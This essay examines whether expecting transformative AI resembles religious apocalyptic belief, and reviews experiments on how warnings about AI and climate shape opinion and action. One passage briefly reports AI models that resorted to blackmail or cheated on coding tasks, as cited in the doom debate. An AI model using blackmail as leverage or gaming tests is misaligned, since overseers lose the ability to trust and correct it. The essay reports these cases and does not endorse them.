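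Soares's choice of words shows how much this matters to campaigners. On PBS's *Think with Krys Boyd*, he said the publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wanted the subtitle to say that superhuman AI "will" kill us all. He and his coauthor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, fought for "would", because the title begins with "if" and people can still change course.

Other writers who expect transformative AI leave no room for that choice. Geraci says that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec treat the rise of superior machines as the inevitable result of evolution. A reader convinced by them has as little reason to campaign against it as someone who thinks God has fixed the date of the end. Two people can therefore expect the same technology in the same decade but disagree about how much control anyone has over it.

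People can also act on their beliefs by helping to bring the technology about. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favor of a nanotechnology program, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on the field. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of the AI industry quoted by Religion News Service, write that nearly all "AI Doomers" consider AI development a net good and that many have built careers on it. Their claim may be too broad, since Soares wants companies to stop building superhuman AI. But someone who believes that careful people can make AI safe has a reason to join an AI company, and a survey that counted only protests and donations would record that person as inactive.

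The evidence for this link is broader than the evidence on saving, but most of it is correlational and very little concerns AI.

### Is expecting transformative AI a religious belief?

Some scholars argue that AI expectations are a version of end-times belief, not just similar to it. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: feeling alienated from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and expecting purified bodies to live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI. In those books, people escape their failing bodies by copying their minds into machines, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees the new world. Moravec expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

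The description fits Kurzweil and Moravec well, but it is a poor fit for a translator worried about her job. It fits only part of what Soares expects, since extinction offers no new world to live in. Geraci also shows that engineers can understand robots through other traditions. When industrial robots were new in Japan, factories often had Shinto priests perform rituals to welcome them. Most research on end-times belief comes from the United States, so even findings that apply to Americans who expect transformative AI may not apply to people who expect it elsewhere.

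Later critics have made the comparison more harshly. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) quotes the philosopher Emile Torres, who blames a "secular religion" on atheists whose lives lacked the meaning that traditional religion provides. According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), the software developer Maciej Cegłowski calls fear of AI "Religion 2.0" and compares it to string theory because nobody can test it by experiment. Johnson's *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying* (2026) describes AI doomsaying as faith in technology disguised as fear, since religious prophets of destruction also promise salvation.

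If Torres is right that people hold this belief because it gives them meaning, they will probably defend it longer when events go against it. But a motive for believing something doesn't make it false. Geraci says these ideas deserve study because they influence funding and policy, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) goes further and argues that the likeness to old prophecies makes AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". Thelot divides apocalyptic stories into six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. But this pattern also fits warnings that could easily be true. Thelot's own examples include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Whether an asteroid will hit the Earth depends on its orbit, even if the warning about it resembles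 a prophecy.

The record of failed prophecies is a better argument for doubting the AI forecast. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses. A simple statistical rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in 200 tries at about one in 202, or 0.5%. Someone who counts the AI forecast as the next item on the list should start out very doubtful. But most of the predictions came from Jewish, Christian or Muslim teaching, and their failure is weak evidence against a forecast based on how machines perform. Even a 0.5% chance is too high to ignore if the forecast is that everyone will die.

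In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas about human extinction, accepts that AI debates resemble religious thought but denies that the resemblance settles anything. He points out that late medieval theologians worried about an all-powerful God whose choices human morality could not constrain. They distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything God could do, and Moynihan compares this to the distinction between AI that shares human values and AI that doesn't. The resemblance may show that religious ideas have survived in secular form, or it may just show that anyone who thinks carefully about a mind much more powerful than their own runs into the same questions.

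Moynihan draws on an older dispute about the idea of progress. In 1949, the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that belief in progress was illegitimate because it was disguised Christian teaching about the end of history. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea, which people had stretched to answer questions Christianity had taught them to ask. Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with AI. The danger can be real while people's picture of it is distorted, for example if they expect a well-designed superintelligence to settle every disagreement.

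A Christian background doesn't seem to be enough to produce this kind of fear, either. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes an earlier forecast that coal would run out and industrial civilization would collapse as a result. Intellectuals knew the argument well, but it made almost no impression on the public. If religious habits of thought turned every technological worry into an apocalypse, the coal forecast should have frightened the public too.

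Moynihan also points out that justice finally prevails in a religious apocalypse, while after an extinction the universe carries on with nobody left to care about justice. This difference could affect what people do. A Christian who expects judgment has a reason to keep promises until the last day and may find the prospect comforting. Someone who expects only extinction has neither that reason nor that comfort. Findings about hopeful believers, including their support for drastic action in the 2026 survey, may therefore apply better to people who expect AI to bring abundance than to those who expect it to cause extinction.

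### How AI forecasts have fared

Defenders of AI forecasts reply that the forecasts, unlike prophecies, are constrained by evidence. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares them with climate science and finds them less credible. All 17 climate models in one assessment correctly projected warming, and ten correctly projected how much. AI researchers had a much worse record in the twentieth century. A 1973 British report described widespread disappointment in the field, and an $850 million Japanese project ended in 1992 with few results.

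A commenter on the essay replied that forecasts had since erred in the other direction. AI had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and progress on standard tests had been faster than forecasters expected. The student conceded that this made AI risk somewhat more credible. Skeptics have made poor forecasts too. Geraci reports that almost all the contributors to a 2008 special report on the subject in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought a computer equal to the human brain was at least centuries away.

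By December 2026, a timeline of centuries looked far too long. That month an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, until then a major open problem in topology. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the papers prove the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. AI had also become much better at paid work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects as well as a professional would. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The economy had not yet changed as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's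 *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

This progress supports forecasts about what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare that claim to theology in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about machines that don't exist yet and never say how present systems would behave if the theory were right. The three run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer.

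Barnett and colleagues' criticism is partly inconsistent. They say Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can't be tested, but they also argue that it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill people, which users rarely if ever see. If so, the theory can be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks, and Barnett and colleagues reply that these are very human kinds of misbehavior. The two sides disagree about what the evidence means, and new evidence could still change their minds. The criticism is fairer when applied to friendly behavior by AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider nearly worthless as evidence of what a system wants.

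Forecasters can also explain away a missed date, as Camping's followers did. According to Programmable Mutter's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay republished from The Economist, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades, a period that ended in 2023. A contributor to an effective altruism forum worries in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* that if AI disappoints investors, forecasters will claim they were right all along and that safety measures held the technology back. Such a claim could be true, so it is more useful to judge forecasters by whether they say in advance what would change their minds.

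### Why behavior is comparable whoever is right

The conclusions about saving, study and activism don't depend on who is right in this argument. In the saving model, a woman who thinks the future has an 80% chance of arriving saves the same amount whether she got that figure from a careful study of AI, a sermon or a dream. She has to decide how much to save before she knows whether she is right, so being right affects only how well the decision turns out.

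Comparing the two groups' behavior also doesn't imply that they are equally gullible. Augenblick and colleagues found Camping's followers normal to deal with, and they cite historians who reject the idea that apocalyptic belief is a sign of mental illness.

The effects of expecting transformative AI are hard to separate from the effects of AI itself, which is already changing some people's jobs and investments. Camping's followers, by contrast, lived in an ordinary economy until May 21, so any change in their saving came from their expectations or from the people around them. If a designer stops paying into her pension in 2027, she may expect the world to change soon, or she may have lost her clients to AI. To tell the difference, researchers would have to record what people expect before AI affects their income, then follow those whose income stays the same.

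## What experiments suggest for public messages about transformative AI

People who warn about transformative AI often stress how soon it could arrive, hoping this will win more support for action. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports a March 2024 test of whether it does.

### Earlier and later dates for losing jobs

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no timeline. The text described experts who thought machines could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry, and gave their views on several policies.

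Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs, and they did not raise support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three messages increased concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy views.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 message significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found the later date more credible. This doesn't establish that the 2060 message worried people more than the 2026 message did, because one message can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it when their effects are almost equal. The release also reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result.

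The study could also have missed modest effects. If each group had about 610 people and half of them supported a policy, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting only changes in support of about 8 percentage points or more.

The earliest of the three dates, 2026, has arrived, and AI has not replaced workers on the scale the text described. Anyone who remembers the 2026 message could fairly count it as a failed forecast, but nobody appears to have asked the participants whether they now trust such forecasts less. People have much more experience of AI now than they did in March 2024, so the same messages might have different effects.

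### From opinions to petitions

Newer experiments have measured both what people think and whether they will act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, report one they ran in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Everyone could then sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

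| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not make more people willing to sign. Its wording may partly explain this, because the politician had already promised to protect workers and readers may have felt less need to do anything themselves.

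About 43% of all participants said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% did. The link to it appeared only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to survey answers, so their petition results concern what people said they would do.

The effects on policy opinions did not last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government happened in the meantime, but the effects of a single statement would probably have faded even without these events.

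### Extinction and present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harms it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

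Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would support the critics, but the result narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely.

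In all groups of the third experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich news release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The experiments support this conclusion for individual readers. But they measured opinions just after people had read a handful of headlines, so they can't show whether years of coverage would change how legislators or donors divide their time and money.

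### Longer conversations

A talk or conversation may change people's views more than a written paragraph does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The audience's median estimate of the risk if companies developed advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But there was no comparison group, and an audience that chose to attend such an event and whose median estimate started at 50% is not typical of the public. Some people may also have repeated a figure they had just heard.

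Better evidence comes from two experiments in which an AI model tried to persuade people in conversation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, and the experiments included real petitions and real donations to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by up to 19.7 percentage points. Yet the researchers found no evidence that conversations that changed attitudes more also changed behavior more.

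This makes the earlier results harder to interpret. Menon and Zhang found that early dates did not change policy opinions, but such dates could still affect whether people call a legislator. The pessimistic statement that changed opinions in three countries might not have led anyone to call one.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Researchers have tested alarming messages about climate change for longer, and on many more people, than alarming messages about AI. In the best-known early study, *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire warnings can make people more skeptical. Many people believe the world is basically just and orderly. A warning of undeserved disaster threatens that belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the warning is false.

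The first experiment compared dire messages about global warming that ended with possible solutions with ones that offered none. It used 97 undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the messages without solutions increased skepticism about climate change, while those with solutions reduced it. In the second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". The task was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world before they answered questions about the climate.

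These samples are too small to support general advice. With about 22 people in each half, the second experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. By comparison, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, found that telling people about the consensus raised their belief in climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

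Feinberg and Willer came to share the concern about sample size. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, a plan for a replication with 6,860 people. Feinberg and Willer both later took part in a broader project by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Its five replications of three highly cited messaging strategies found limited evidence that any of the strategies persuades people.

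The largest test of gloomy messaging, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), was a trial with 59,440 people in 63 countries. It compared 11 messages and exercises with a control group that read a passage of literature. The gloomy message said that if readers worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". This message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other message.

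The researchers also gave participants a tedious task that raised money for tree planting. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each completed page paid for one tree to be planted. Those who had read the gloomy text completed fewer pages than the control group. The text also appeared to reduce support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

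Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), by members of the research team, attributes the drop in tree planting to helplessness. Fatigue could also explain it, since the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and people may have had less patience left for the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for that time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other messages seemed to increase tree planting. The trial is good evidence that a message can spread well without getting people to make an effort, but weaker evidence that gloom itself makes people give up.

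In another trial, imagining a bad future had a better effect. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues randomly assigned 7,624 Americans to one of 17 exercises or a control group (*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, 2025). The exercise that most increased intentions to act asked people to imagine living through a climate disaster that society could have prevented. It also made them angrier and more afraid. Only 380 people did this exercise, and the researchers measured intentions rather than effort, but the result counts against any simple rule that frightening people discourages them.

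### When fear leads to action

Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, may explain these mixed results. Frightened people can try to reduce either the danger or their fear. They are more likely to tackle the danger if they believe that they can take the recommended step (self-efficacy) and that it will help (response efficacy). If they believe neither, they can still reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

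A warning about AI that ends with the number of a senator's office makes calling easy, but calling will seem useful only to readers who think senators pay attention to calls. The Resilience article adds that fear appeals work best when they ask for something people need to do only once. A call before a vote meets that condition, unlike a permanent change of habits.

The largest trial of political action supports the efficacy part of this theory. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured steps such as joining a climate group or committing to attend a demonstration. The most consistently effective message increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. It described successful campaigns, including one by the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group, and told readers that taking part could make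 them happier and help them form friendships.

That message combined several ingredients and contained little threat, so the trial can't show that fear and efficacy work better together than efficacy does alone. Sinclair and colleagues' results complicate the theory further. Telling people how much various actions would reduce emissions made them think the actions mattered more, but it didn't make them intend to do more. Imagining a preventable disaster strengthened people's intentions but not their belief that the actions mattered. To test the combination properly, researchers would have to compare four groups, with messages that present a threat, a useful action, both or neither. They do not appear to have done this with messages about AI.

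Actions that require sacrifice are also harder to influence than opinions. Voelkel and colleagues tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

### Advice for messages about AI

The best-supported advice is to include an action that readers can take and have reason to think will work. The evidence is strong for climate campaigns because it includes a randomized trial of more than 30,000 people. It is weaker for AI, where nobody has tested the advice directly. A good message would include the name of a bill, what it requires, the date of the vote and how readers can contact their representative. An example of a similar campaign that succeeded would help readers believe that calling is worthwhile.

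The action should also be one that people support. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 66% preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI and 21% preferred a ban on more powerful systems. When the alternative was no regulation at all, 78% chose standards and 8% chose no regulation. The poll is weak evidence about what would mobilize people, because the institute works on AI policy and wrote the questions, and because preferring a policy in a poll is much easier than campaigning for it. But it suggests that a request for specific safeguards would meet less resistance than a request for a ban.

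Messages should also name human choices as the cause. The evidence for this is weak and mainly correlational. In the survey PsyPost described, for example, people who felt some control over the end of the world were more supportive of drastic action. The text Menon and Zhang used described advances in technology replacing workers without mentioning decisions by companies or governments, so readers may have seen little that policy could change. An experiment could compare "AI will replace nurses by 2035" with "hospitals may choose to replace nurses with AI by 2035, and the law can limit how they do it".

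Forecasters should give a range with odds instead of a single date. Experiments provide moderately good evidence that an early date gains little support, but only weak evidence for ranges, because none of these trials compared a range with a date. The main argument for ranges is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and an 80% chance by 2060. If she puts only 2030 in the headline, readers will see a failed prediction four times out of five even if her odds are right. Repeated failures may make readers trust her less, as with dated climate forecasts, although nobody has measured the loss of trust. The range must still be narrow enough to rule something out. JD Vance's remark that the end might be months or thousands of years away can't be proved wrong, but it is too vague to help anyone plan.

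Public messages should not tell people to stop saving or studying. No experiment has tested such a message, but uncertainty is a strong reason to avoid it, because the advice would reach people who face very different risks. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI needs more savings, and someone who stops saving will have much less to retire on if the expected transformation doesn't come. A woman who plans to save the same amount every year from 25 to 65, earning 4% a year after inflation, loses about 41% of her retirement fund if she skips the first ten years. A student deciding whether to leave college faces a similar risk.

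A person who is nearly certain of extinction may reasonably decide to save less, and can say so when asked. That is different from advising an audience to save less without knowing their incomes, families or beliefs.

Finally, campaigners should judge messages by what people do after reading them. The evidence for this is strong. Across 63 countries, gloomy messages were shared the most, but people who read them did less work to get trees planted. The AI conversations that changed attitudes most also did not reliably change behavior most. A campaign that wants calls to Congress should send two versions of its message to random halves of its mailing list and count the calls from each half.

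### Whether softening a true warning misleads people

Some people object that this advice puts persuasion ahead of honesty. If AI really might kill everyone, a calm message with a phone number could make the danger seem ordinary. One reader of the Resilience article called it "manipulative" to claim that people who express horror at the state of the world are doing harm. Another argued that the changes needed are so drastic that only a very gloomy message could win support for them. People who doubt the danger also press for softer warnings about AI. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a Nature editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and urged people to discuss actual risks.

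Most of the advice makes a warning more accurate. A forecaster who is unsure of the date describes her belief better with a range of years than with a single year. Companies and governments decide whether and how to build AI, so naming them adds a fact. A warning can tell readers what they can do without understating the danger. The Resilience paper also rejects withholding facts about the climate, and reports that a plain statement of the scientific consensus did better than a gloomy message on every measure except sharing.

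The experiments also give campaigners no reason to avoid the word "extinction". Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk increased concern about it without consistently reducing concern about anything else. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% can say "about three in ten" and then explain which decisions would lower it. She would mislead her readers if she said only that AI "poses challenges", or if she said that everyone will die.

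The reply works less well for someone who thinks the danger is great and that nothing can be done. Fear-appeal research suggests that she would get a better response if she recommended an action anyway, but recommending one she believes is useless would be dishonest. She can still describe the danger and why she despairs, but she should expect the message to produce little action. Most people who warn the public about AI campaign for particular laws or research and presumably think these could help, so they don't face this problem.
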